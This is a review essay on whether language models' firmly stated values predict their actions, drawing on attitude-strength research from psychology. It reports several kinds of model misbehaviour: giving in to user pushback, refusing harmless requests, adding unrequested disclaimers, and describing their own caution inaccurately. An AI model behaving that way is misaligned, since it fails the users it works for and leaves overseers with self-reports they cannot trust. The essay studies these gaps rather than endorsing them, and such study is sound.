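# Attitude strength in language models: do firmly stated values predict what a model does?

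## What attitude strength means and how it might apply to a language model

In social psychology, attitude strength means how durable an attitude is and how much it affects thought and behaviour. Psychologists use it to explain why two people who give the same answer on a questionnaire may later behave quite differently. Researchers now give similar questionnaires to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, and face the same difficulty, since models that give the same answer may also behave differently.

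Suppose a model rates both honesty and animal welfare six out of six. It tells a user that her business plan rests on an arithmetic mistake, even though she clearly hopes for praise. Later, working as a travel agent, it books a family seats at a bullfight without comment. The equal ratings didn't predict that the model would act on one value and not the other. Could another measurement have predicted this, such as how consistently the model repeats each rating, or how easily a user can persuade the model to change it?

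The example is invented, but the bullfight is plausible. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tested whether ten leading models act on concern for animals when they work as agents. At default settings, none scored above 65%, the level expected by chance, and nine scored significantly below it. Even for a single value, a model can describe its behavior the same way across situations but act differently in them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back, one exam subject at a time. It answered 0% for every subject. Its actual rate varied by subject, and its answers didn't help identify the subjects where it gave in most often.

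### Attitudes, values and strength

An attitude is an overall evaluation, favourable or unfavourable, of a person, thing or issue, such as bullfighting. A value is a more general goal or standard, such as security or benevolence, that bears on many issues and often competes with other values. Much of the work on language models uses a list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory sorts human values into ten broad types, including self-direction, universalism, tradition and power. Psychologists developed the idea of strength for attitudes, so applying it to values stretches it a little, even when the values are people's.

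A model's *stated value* is what it says it values or prefers when asked. Its *enacted value* is the value that its choices, advice or task behaviour favour. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured both in ten models. For stated values, they used a standard questionnaire of forty short portraits, which the model rates from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". For enacted values, they turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each of four actions expresses a different value. They scored each of ten values by how often the model chose the action expressing it, then compared these scores with those from the questionnaire. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants.

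*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) uses a narrower comparison. A model first rates a value in a particular setting and then chooses between two actions, one that expresses the value and one that goes against it. In one case, GPT-4o-mini rejected "social power" as a value in matters of health in Nigeria, then picked the action that expressed it. Shen and colleagues use "values" and "actions" as labels for measurements, without claiming that models have human-like minds, and the word "attitude" calls for the same caution.

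*Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) quotes a definition of attitude strength from the attitude literature: "the extent to which attitudes manifest the qualities of durability and impactfulness". A durable attitude is stable over time and resists change, while an impactful one guides behaviour and biases how a person handles relevant information. Psychologists distinguish these defining features from predictors of strength, which include certainty, importance, extremity and accessibility (how readily the attitude comes to mind).

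To test whether strong values guide behaviour, researchers need to measure strength without looking at the behaviour, for example through certainty or resistance to argument, and then check whether the behaviour follows. If a strong value is defined as one that guides behaviour, the claim is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. Every *strength measure*, meaning any quantity that researchers propose as a machine counterpart of attitude strength, therefore has to be independent of the behaviour it is used to predict. Some psychologists also doubt that strength is one property. They regard it as an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes, in which case one measure could predict behaviour while another did not.

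### How a language model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The model picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. It answers questionnaire items the same way, so an answer of "6" may have had a probability of 0.95 or 0.4.

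How often the likeliest token wins also depends on a setting called *temperature*. The network first produces a raw score u for each token. The software divides every score by the temperature τ and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* illustrates the effect of temperature (τ) with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network's scores stay the same, but the top word's probability falls from 0.95 at τ = 0.1 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5, 0.44 at τ = 1 and 0.27, close to an even split, at τ = 10. If a researcher asked the same model the same question a hundred times, the top answer would therefore appear about 95 times at τ = 0.1 but about 44 times at τ = 1. A model may repeat an answer often only because the temperature is low.

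The *context window* is the text that the model can use at any moment: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. It can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A conversation changes the context and the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. It does not change the network's *weights*, the numbers set during training. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the model doesn't retain information from a conversation after it ends.

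A model computes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so a value it has stated, such as an intention to resist pressure, can influence its later behaviour just by being in that text. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.47 between stated intentions and behaviour on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) when both took place in one conversation. The correlation collapsed when they moved the two into separate conversations. In a *separate-conversation test*, the stated value and the behaviour come from conversations that share no text.

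A model's weights change only in training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, to favour the kinds of response that human or machine judges preferred, and to solve problems with checkable answers. Preference training makes some responses more probable than others, so it could teach a model to endorse honesty in conversation without much changing how it behaves in other tasks. Experiments can test whether this happens.

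### Intensity and moderation

Discussions of firm values often conflate two claims. The intensity claim is that the more a model prefers something, the more its behaviour will match. The moderation claim is that firmness is a *moderator*, a variable that changes how closely two others are related, in this case a model's stated values and its behaviour. Suppose a model rates honesty at six and tradition at two. If the intensity claim is right, we should see more honest acts than traditional ones. To make a prediction from the moderation claim, we also need to know how firmly the model states each value, because the ratings should be a better guide to behaviour for firmly stated values, including those it firmly rates low.

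An equation keeps the claims apart:

B = b0 + b1 S + b2 C + b3 (S × C)

Here S is the stated value, C is a strength measure such as certainty, and B is how far behaviour favours the value. The coefficient b1 carries the intensity claim and b3 the moderation claim. Gathering the terms that contain S gives its slope, the amount by which B rises when S rises by one unit:

slope on S = b1 + b3 C

With b1 = 0.2 and b3 = 0.5, the slope is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 for a weakly held value (C = 0.2) and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 for a firmly held one (C = 0.9). The same difference in what the model says therefore predicts a difference in what it does that is more than twice as large when the value is firmly held. If b3 were zero, the slope would be 0.2 at every level of firmness, and measuring C would not help a researcher judge when to trust a statement.

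The equation also fits honesty and the bullfight. If both stated values have S = 1, honesty has C = 0.9, animal welfare has C = 0.2 and b2 is zero, predicted behaviour differs by 0.35 although the statements are identical. But these two values alone could not establish moderation. A positive b2, meaning that behaviour generally favours whatever the model is sure about, would produce the same gap. Values that the model rejects can distinguish the two explanations. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) scores each stated value as +1, 0 or −1, according to whether the model would encourage it, stay neutral or discourage it. A positive b2 makes behaviour favour even the values that the model firmly rejects, whereas a positive b3 makes behaviour turn against them. A test therefore needs statements that vary, and the slope on S can't be estimated from Llama's uniform 0%.

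Intensity and firmness are hard to separate in practice. Conner and Norman explain that an ordinary seven-point scale combines direction (which side of the midpoint an answer falls on) and extremity (how far from the midpoint it falls) in a single number. Asking about intensity and firmness in separate questions may not help much. In *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?*, a study of 3,559 people, the measure of intention correlated at 0.83 with the measure of intention strength.

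In language models, the stability of a value is also hard to separate from its extremity. A model can average 6 on a six-point scale only by answering 6 every time, so its most extreme values will always look perfectly stable. An average of 3.5 could come from an equal mix of 3s and 4s or of 1s and 6s. Unless a study controls for extremity, a finding that stable values predict behavior better may only show that extreme values do.

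Also, b3 does not have to be positive. Strong attitudes often guide people's behaviour better than weak ones, but *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field, reports that people whose weak attitudes are threatened sometimes act more extremely to restore their certainty.

A direct test of the moderation claim measures S, C and B for the same set of values and checks whether the slope on S rises with C. Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.32 between S and B, but the figure doesn't account for C, so it bears only on intensity. The same limit applies to Blandfort and Pawar's study, in which twelve model versions predicted their own conduct on nine behavioural tests from a description of the situation. Their predictions correlated with the measured behaviour at only 0.04. Averages this low could mean that statements are poor guides to behaviour in general, or that a few firmly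 stated values predict it well and many others do not. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a measure of firmness.

### Human indicators and machine measures

Most of the proposed values of C imitate an indicator that psychologists use with people.

| Indicator in people | Proposed machine measure | How close the pairing is |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty: confidence that one's attitude is correct and clear | How concentrated the answer probabilities are | Loose |
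| Accessibility: how readily the attitude comes to mind | How readily the model raises or uses a value without a prompt for it | Loose; response time has no obvious counterpart |
| Stability: the same attitude when asked again later | Answer stability: the same answer across repeated samples, rephrasings, formats or conversations | Loose; no time passes for the model |
| Resistance: the attitude survives persuasion | The stated position survives counter-argument or social pressure within a conversation | Fairly close |
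| Persistence: the attitude lasts through time and experience | The trained value survives later training for something else | Partial |

Certainty in people corresponds only loosely to token probability in a model. A person who reports certainty is judging their own attitude, while a token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next. Researchers can instead ask a model for a confidence score. But in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tested whether six models could be talked out of their stated beliefs, asking for confidence scores made the models easier to persuade, the opposite of what the human literature would suggest.

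Psychologists measure how accessible an attitude is by timing the answer, and a fast evaluation counts as accessible. This method is hard to apply to a language model, which makes one pass through its network for each token however hard the question is. The delay before its first word therefore carries little information about accessibility. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but its length varies with the difficulty of the task and the habits instilled by training. Whether a model mentions a value spontaneously is a substitute for response time, but it measures something rather different.

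In people, stability and persistence are nearly the same property, since an attitude that lasts will show up again at the next interview. In models they are separate. A researcher can put a question to the same weights a thousand times in an afternoon, and any variation in the answers must come from sampling, wording or context. Huang and colleagues ran their models at the lowest available temperature and still found that questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% on average across five wordings of the instructions, compared with 2.5% for the choices in the advice scenarios. Testing persistence requires new training, which alters the weights directly and has no close parallel in human life. Resistance applies to models most directly, because people and models can be tested in nearly the same way, by having them state a position, hear objections and state it again. Even so, a model's change of position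 normally ends with the conversation, whereas a person who gives way may stay persuaded for years.

The table omits two other candidates. The first is *preference strength*, which is how far a model's fitted choice probabilities lie from indifference. A model that picks one outcome over another 95% of the time has a stronger preference than one that picks it 55% of the time. Preference strength is closer to extremity than to certainty, and it seems to belong with the intensity claim. The second candidate is the model's activations, which researchers can inspect in any model whose weights are public. Activations may show how strongly the network represents a value before it starts to answer, which is information psychologists can't get about people from questionnaires.

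## What studies of people found about strong and weak attitudes

Psychologists have tested for about half a century whether people's strong attitudes predict their behavior better than weak ones do. A typical study measures one attitude in many people, records what each person later does, and correlates the two. If strength moderates this relationship, the correlation should be higher among people who hold the attitude strongly.

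### Accessibility

The psychologist Russell Fazio proposed an influential explanation of why strong attitudes might predict behaviour better than weak ones. In his model, an attitude is a link in memory between an object and a summary evaluation of it. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, places these links on a continuum. At one end, a person has no stored evaluation and must form one on the spot, as someone indifferent to college basketball would if asked to rate a coach. At the other end, seeing the object brings the evaluation to mind whether or not the person wants it to. The evaluation then affects how the person sees the object, and the person can act on it without deliberately weighing pros and cons. A weakly linked evaluation may never come to mind when the person acts.

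Fazio treats response time, the usual measure of accessibility, as an approximation of how likely an evaluation is to come to mind automatically. In *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, Powell and Fazio (1984) had people express an attitude zero, one, three or six times on a survey. Those who had expressed it more often later answered faster when asked about it. Fazio also describes an experiment on disuse, in which people read the names of strongly liked or disliked things aloud up to forty times, in a task where their opinions didn't matter. A day later, those names were less likely to trigger the evaluation.

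Fazio and Williams used the method outside the laboratory during the 1984 US presidential election. Months before the vote, they asked townspeople for their attitudes to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale and timed the answers. Attitudes predicted votes well in general, and better when they were more accessible. Cooke (2002), in *Moderation of cognition-behaviour consistency by properties of cognition*, gives the correlation between attitude and vote as 0.88 for the 60 people who answered faster and 0.72 for the 61 who answered more slowly. Squared, these correlations mean that attitudes accounted for about 77% of the variation in voting in the first group and 52% in the second.

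The election study could not show that accessibility caused the difference, since the fast answerers may have followed politics more closely. An earlier experiment by Fazio and three colleagues tested this more directly by having some people express their attitudes to a set of puzzles once and others three times. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) reports that those attitudes correlated with later behaviour at 0.30 in the first group and 0.48 in the second. But each group had only about 40 people, and groups that small often differ this much by chance. When Cooke pooled three experiments that manipulated accessibility through repetition, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.56, a difference just short of statistical significance.

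Psychologists disagree about whether people store attitudes in memory and retrieve them. Koriat and Adiv (2011) trace the disagreement to the observations that most attitudes rarely change in daily life, yet experimenters can change them quite easily. Some theorists conclude that people construct an attitude each time someone asks about it. Fazio replies that people construct only the weak ones, and cites an experiment by Chaiken and Baldwin. Their questionnaire paired the words "occasionally" and "frequently" with environmental habits so that participants would agree that they did either many green things or many harmful ones. This changed how favourable to environmentalism participants said they were only if they had earlier given inconsistent answers on two attitude measures.

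### How much each property matters

*Moderation of cognition-intention and cognition-behaviour relations* (Cooke and Sheeran, 2004) pooled 44 studies to compare accessibility with six other properties, and concluded that temporal stability was the strongest moderator overall. The figures below come from Cooke's doctoral thesis, which contains the same meta-analysis. Each row compares the attitude–behaviour correlation in people who scored high and low on the property. The last column converts the statistical test of that difference into a correlation, so that the properties can be ranked.

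| Property | Comparisons | Correlation, strong attitudes | Correlation, weak attitudes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal stability: little change between two measurements | 3 | 0.65 | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| Certainty | 4 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Affective–cognitive consistency: feelings and beliefs agree | 6 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Low ambivalence: few mixed reactions | 6 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
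| Accessibility | 10 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Direct experience | 10 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Involvement: the issue matters personally | 2 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The top row is based on only three comparisons, and one study of contraception supplied 179 of the 254 people with stable attitudes. In the smallest comparison, on donating food over the internet, the pattern reversed, with a correlation of 0.39 for stable attitudes and 0.48 for unstable ones.

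The evidence on intentions is firmer. All ten comparisons found that stable intentions predict behaviour better than unstable ones. The effect size for stability was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for accessibility, 0.16 for certainty and 0.09 for direct experience. Easier tests don't explain the larger effect, because in the attitude studies the average gap between measuring the attitude and observing the behaviour was 22 weeks for stability and under two weeks for the other three.

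When people are familiar with an object, years of past behaviour could make their attitude accessible and also make them likely to repeat that behaviour. To get better evidence about causes, Glasman and Albarracín included only studies in which people met something new, such as an unfamiliar puzzle or a proposal for university exams, stated an attitude, and then had a chance to act. These studies covered 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants, mostly college students in laboratories. The average correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.52.

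Among conditions from the same research report, the attitude–behaviour correlation was again most strongly associated with stability (r = 0.66), followed by confidence (0.44) and accessibility (0.40). Across different reports, stability still had a clear effect, but the effects of confidence and accessibility were small and could have been due to chance. Glasman and Albarracín attribute this partly to differences in procedure, since response times from different laboratories are hard to compare. Splitting the studies into high and low on each property gave modest differences in the average attitude–behaviour correlation: 0.59 versus 0.53 for stability, 0.59 versus 0.52 for confidence, and 0.59 versus 0.55 for accessibility.

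Part of the stability effect also follows almost directly from the definition of stability. Glasman and Albarracín defined it as how little an attitude changed between a first report and a later one, and examined how well the first report predicted behaviour. If someone's attitude changes after the first report, that report will predict their behaviour badly even if they act faithfully on the new attitude.

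Attitudes based on direct experience predicted behaviour better once the analysis controlled for how much the subject mattered to participants and how mixed their impressions were. Without those controls, they seemed to predict it worse. Many of these studies had participants play with puzzles that meant little to them, and free play gives people both good and bad impressions.

Some of the largest differences in how well attitudes predicted behaviour came from how closely the question matched the behaviour, not from how firmly people held the attitude. The correlation averaged 0.54 when people stated the attitude and acted on it in similarly public or private settings, and 0.37 when one was public and the other private. It was 0.58 for attitudes towards an act, such as voting for an exam policy, and 0.44 for attitudes towards the policy itself. It was 0.56 when people thought about their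 feelings before playing for fun or about their reasons before a practical task, and 0.23 when these were swapped. If a study compares strong and weak attitudes but its questions match behaviour more closely for one group, researchers could easily mistake the effect of matching for an effect of strength.

### One property or many

Krosnick and colleagues (1993) tested whether certainty, importance, accessibility and the rest all reflect a single underlying strength, which would let a researcher average them into one score. They studied ten properties of attitudes, including extremity, knowledge and direct experience, using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables behind a set of correlations. According to Cooke's summary, many of the properties correlated, but a single-factor model described them poorly. The best exploratory solution had five factors, none of which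 covered more than three properties.

*Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes*, a study of five indicators, found only two factors, commitment to a position and embeddedness. Embeddedness is how closely the attitude is tied to a person's self-concept and values. Both factors were associated with stronger intentions to act, but only commitment was associated with judging evidence selectively and with attitudes becoming more extreme.

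The number of factors depends heavily on the method, because properties that correlate enough to be grouped together can still carry different information. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, describe Visser's analysis of attitudes to capital punishment and abortion. An exploratory analysis, which lets the data suggest the groupings, put importance, knowledge and careful thought in one group, and certainty, extremity and affective–cognitive consistency in another. Visser then used the same correlations in a confirmatory analysis, which checks whether a model specified in advance can reproduce the data. On her index of misfit, 0.06 or lower is acceptable. A model that treated importance and knowledge as a single factor scored 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion, while a model that separated them scored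 0.03 and 0.06.

Eaton and colleagues argue that more factor analysis won't settle the matter, and that researchers should ask whether the properties have the same causes and effects. Certainty and importance differ in their causes and effects. In a study of voters, people who were certain of their view on a policy were less likely to find any candidate except their preferred one acceptable, but how important the policy was to them made no difference. Both certainty and importance predicted an intention to vote, but only importance predicted who voted. People who were certain of their view and also considered the issue important were especially likely to write to officials or attend public meetings. In other research, Visser and Krosnick found that importance, certainty, perceived knowledge and openness to change were related in different ways to education, gender and race, which is hard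 to explain if all four measure the same thing.

I find this evidence from consequences more persuasive than the fit statistics.

The turnout result shows that choosing the wrong measure leads to a wrong prediction about behaviour, not just that the two measures are statistically distinct, which is all a good fit shows.

Visser grouped certainty with extremity, so the people who were certain may also have held more extreme attitudes. Extreme attitudes are spread more widely along the scale, and a wider spread raises a correlation even when the slope stays the same. Some of the gap between 0.46 and 0.08 in the table above may therefore reflect extremity.

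### Certainty about a mixed attitude

Psychologists long assumed that certainty crystallizes an attitude, making it more durable and influential whatever its content. Krosnick had objected early on that crystallization was "more a metaphor than a concept that can readily be operationalized". *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) tested the assumption against the amplification hypothesis, which holds that certainty magnifies whatever effect an attitude already has. This hypothesis predicts that a person whose reactions to a policy are all favourable will resist persuasion more as she becomes more certain. Mixed reactions may mainly leave her open to argument, in which case greater certainty should make her more open.

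Three experiments raised or lowered certainty in people with one-sided and mixed attitudes. Greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and mixed attitudes less resistant, as the amplification hypothesis predicts and the crystallization hypothesis does not. The coefficient b3 in the equation from the previous section could therefore be positive for one-sided attitudes and negative for mixed ones. A study that pooled the two might find no moderation, even though certainty affected both kinds of attitude.

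But mixed attitudes don't always predict behaviour badly. Cooke cites two product-choice studies in which more ambivalent people's intentions matched their attitudes more closely, perhaps because ambivalence had made them think harder. Glasman and Albarracín similarly found that, among people with two-sided information, the correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.50 for those strongly motivated to think about the issue and below 0.40 for the rest.

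### The strength of values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns attitudes to particular things, such as a candidate or a puzzle. Research on values has mostly examined how a value strengthens the attitudes tied to it. In the first of three experiments in *Values and attitude certainty* (2022), 190 undergraduates read an editorial attacking civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then told some of them, falsely, that their thoughts were strongly based in their values, and told others that the basis was weak.

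The feedback did not change participants' attitudes to the policies, but it did change their sense of knowing what those attitudes were, which averaged 6.36 out of 9 after the "strong" feedback and 5.57 after the "weak". Their sense that the attitudes were correct did not differ reliably. Certainty therefore has at least two parts, with different sources. Earlier studies found that repeating an attitude makes it feel clearer, while learning that others agree makes it feel more correct. In the later experiments, greater clarity went with stronger intentions to act, though these intentions were only statements about behaviour.

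Values can also be more or less accessible. *Values and attitude certainty* cites work in which making a value more accessible changed other attitudes linked to it, so a value's effects may spread beyond the topic that brought it to mind. The nearest evidence on behaviour is *Bridging the Intention-Behaviour 'Gap'* (Godin, Conner and Sheeran, 2005), which analysed six datasets on smoking, speeding, exercise and precautions against infection. People whose intentions were more in line with their moral norms were more likely to act than people whose intentions were more in line with their attitudes. A moral norm is close to a value, but this finding is about what intentions are based on, so it doesn't show that people act most reliably on the values they hold most firmly.

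### What this predicts for other systems

If another system's attitudes work as people's do, stability across separate occasions should best predict which attitudes it acts on. The next best predictors should be certainty and agreement between different measures of the same attitude. Accessibility should help a little, and should matter most when the system acts without deliberating. Cooke notes that Fazio's theory gives accessibility a smaller role when people stop to weigh several sources of information.

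People with stable attitudes should also change their answers less when a question is asked in a different way. In one of Cooke's experiments, changing the rating scale shifted the answers of people with unstable intentions but not those of people with stable ones. This suggests testing the stability of a language model's answers by varying the format of a question as well as repeating it.

Measures of attitude strength can be expected to correlate only weakly with one another. Glasman and Albarracín found a correlation of 0.06 between accessibility and stability, and Cooke's analysis of properties of intentions placed the two on separate factors. They are not wholly independent, since repeating an attitude seems to increase both. But if every measure of strength in some system correlated highly, a researcher should suspect that they share a common ingredient, such as extremity. Researchers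 could keep weakly correlated measures, provided they tested each one against behaviour separately.

Miller and Peterson (2004) divide measures of strength into operative ones, which come from the process of answering, and meta-attitudinal ones, which come from asking people about their attitudes. The studies of people give no general reason to prefer either kind, because stability and accessibility, both operative, are near opposite ends of the table, with self-reported certainty between them.

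Applying these predictions to a single language model assumes that a pattern found across people also holds across one individual's attitudes. The human studies compare people with one another, such as voters who answered quickly and voters who answered slowly about the same two candidates. A test on one model would instead compare its values, for example by measuring whether it acts more consistently on honesty than on tradition. Strength could distinguish consistent people from inconsistent ones without predicting which of one person's attitudes will guide what they do.

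## Repeated questionnaires: are stably stated values the ones models act on?

In people, the attitudes that changed least between two measurements predicted behaviour best. The same comparison should be easy to make with language models. Many studies have measured how stable models' answers are, and many have compared what models say with what they do, but very few have tested whether a model acts more reliably on the values it states most stably.

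### Measuring answer stability

Researchers measure stability by asking a model the same thing repeatedly. They can repeat the prompt exactly, paraphrase the question, reorder the answer options, translate the prompt into another language, or ask for a long answer instead of a short one.

A simple index of stability is the chance that two answers, picked at random from all those the model gave, are the same. If the model answers N times and gives answer k on n_k occasions, the index is

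A = Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times, in ten wordings, to rate honesty from 1 to 6. It answers 6 nine times and 5 once, so A = (9 × 8 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.80. For tradition it answers 2 five times, 3 three times and 4 twice, so A = (20 + 6 + 2) / 90 = 0.31. The index treats a 2 and a 3 as just as different as a 1 and a 6, so for rating scales it helps to report the spread of the ratings as well.

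The consistency score depends on what the researcher varies. A model that always picks the first option would say yes all ten times it was asked "yes or no?" and score 1.0, but only because "yes" always came first. If the researcher put "no" first in five of the ten, the model would give five of each answer and score 0.44.

Many studies instead score a whole set of values twice and correlate the two profiles. This correlation stays high as long as the values keep roughly the same relative scores, even if some individual answers change. It also gives one number for the whole model, whereas testing whether more stable values predict behavior better requires a stability score for each value.

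### How stable stated values are

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) asked models about controversial and uncontroversial topics from different countries, and measured how consistent their answers were across paraphrases and across questions on the same topic. One measure was entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out. All the models were most consistent in English and on American topics, even Yi, which is from a Chinese developer. Stability may therefore partly reflect how much text on a subject a model saw in training.

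By contrast, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, cited in Gu, Wang and Han, 2025, *Alignment Revisited*) documented cultural inconsistencies in models' responses across prompts.

Models' value profiles on standard questionnaires change little when the questionnaire is translated. Huang and colleagues gave their ten models the forty-portrait questionnaire in English and in a validated Chinese version. The correlation between the two profiles ranged from 0.954 for ByteDance's Seed-1.6 to 0.991 for Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2. But the scores shifted when the researchers reworded the instructions, so scores can change somewhat even when profiles are highly correlated.

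Models also describe their habits consistently from one run to the next, but their descriptions can depend on the question format. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about tendencies that vary between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item thirty times, always in a fresh conversation, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. The items covered the same tendencies in two formats, statements to rate and short scenarios with four options. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

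A person's ratings of different values also form a pattern. Someone who rates power highly, for example, is unlikely to rate benevolence highly too. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a 57-item value questionnaire 300 times per prompt to look for this pattern. Standard prompts didn't produce it. Telling the model to answer as a person who cares about one particular value, such as protecting the environment, brought the correlations much closer to those in human data. A single added sentence can therefore change a model's answers across the whole questionnaire, so a stable set of default answers is weak evidence of what the model will state in another role.

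Answer length makes a difference too. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long answers from five families of small open models. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should disclose her health status. Telling people expressed values such as honesty and courage, while keeping quiet expressed privacy and independence. An algorithm designed to rate players in team games used these choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each of 301 values. For the long answers, the models wrote five, ten or twenty arguments about each dilemma, starting with those closest to their own preferences. Values that appeared earlier scored higher.

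The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences improved the match modestly. Preferences inferred from ten and from twenty arguments agreed better with each other than either did with those inferred from five.

Length is probably not the only reason for the weak correlation. Nair and Wang inferred values from the choices in short answers and from the order of arguments in long ones, so the two methods could disagree even if the model's preferences were the same. The short answers are also choices between actions, so the study partly compares enacted values with stated ones. Random variation also weakens the correlation. When Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to the same dilemmas, the preferences inferred from one model, OLMo, agreed poorly from sample to sample, and preferences that vary this much can't correlate closely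 with anything else.

### Comparing statements with actions

Shen and colleagues compared models' value ratings with their choices using ValueActionLens, a framework containing 14,800 actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. They found substantial mismatches, and their size varied considerably between scenarios and between models. These results show how often stated values fail to predict choices, but not whether unstably stated values fail more often than stable ones.

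Huang and colleagues' results show that a model's stated values can be stable without accurately predicting how it acts. The stated value profiles correlated above 0.95 between English and Chinese, but only 0.32, on average, with the values the same models enacted when giving advice. Random error can't explain much of this gap, because the choices in the advice scenarios were also stable, even at higher temperatures.

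However, the correlation of 0.32 is imprecise. Because it is based on only ten values, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models adds little precision, because their enacted values were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair. People had a correlation of 0.41, but their answers were noisy. When the researchers repeated a few scenarios within a session, people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. This noise probably lowered the human correlation more than the models', so the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

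Contreras compared models with one another, as most human studies compare people. The models answered twenty ordinary requests five times each, producing 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the same five tendencies as the questionnaire. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at an average of 0.09 across the five tendencies. The ratings were noisy, but reliable enough that accurate self-descriptions could have correlated with them at between 0.55 and 0.78.

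The result for caution is especially informative because people rated this tendency most reliably. Models' self-reported caution correlated with the ratings at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but with 25 models even this could be due to chance. Scales whose items agreed more with one another were not reliably more accurate. The deference items agreed most, yet self-reported deference correlated with the ratings at −0.10.

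Blandfort and Pawar also report that models forecast their own behaviour consistently but poorly. When the researchers split the forecasts into halves, the two halves agreed, so noise in the answers doesn't explain the poor forecasts. Presenting each situation as a conflict between the model's stated values raised the correlation with behaviour only from 0.04 to 0.09.

Gu and colleagues tested individual principles with 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten paraphrases. They then gave the same models concrete cases and measured the deviation, which is the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it varied widely between questions. GPT-4.1 reversed itself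 completely on one question about risk, a deviation of 1.0, while Gemini had a deviation of 0 on a question about fairness. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, though it did take sides in concrete cases.

Some of these deviations aren't inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. It chose not to swerve when that would kill two people, which Gu and colleagues counted as a deviation. But the general question was only about sacrificing one life, and a person could accept that trade and refuse the other without contradiction. Another question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is a belief about other people and not one of the model's own values. The averages of 0.37 and 0.36 therefore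 probably overstate how often the models went against their stated principles.

### Are the more stable answers better guides?

To learn whether a model's stable answers better predict what it does, researchers need to compare items within the same model. The closest published analysis is in an appendix to *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026).

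The researchers took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as advice, for example "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." Each of 25 models rated its agreement with every statement from 1 to 7. They also wrote sixteen scenarios per statement, each a request for advice on choosing between an action that supports the statement and one that opposes it. Human checkers removed the faulty scenarios, leaving 2,262, and each model answered every remaining scenario twenty times.

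The models' advice was very stable. Even in scenarios that divided human annotators about evenly, an average of more than 91% of a model's twenty answers recommended the same action. But the advice often conflicted with the models' self-ratings. All 25 models had rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios without a clear human consensus.

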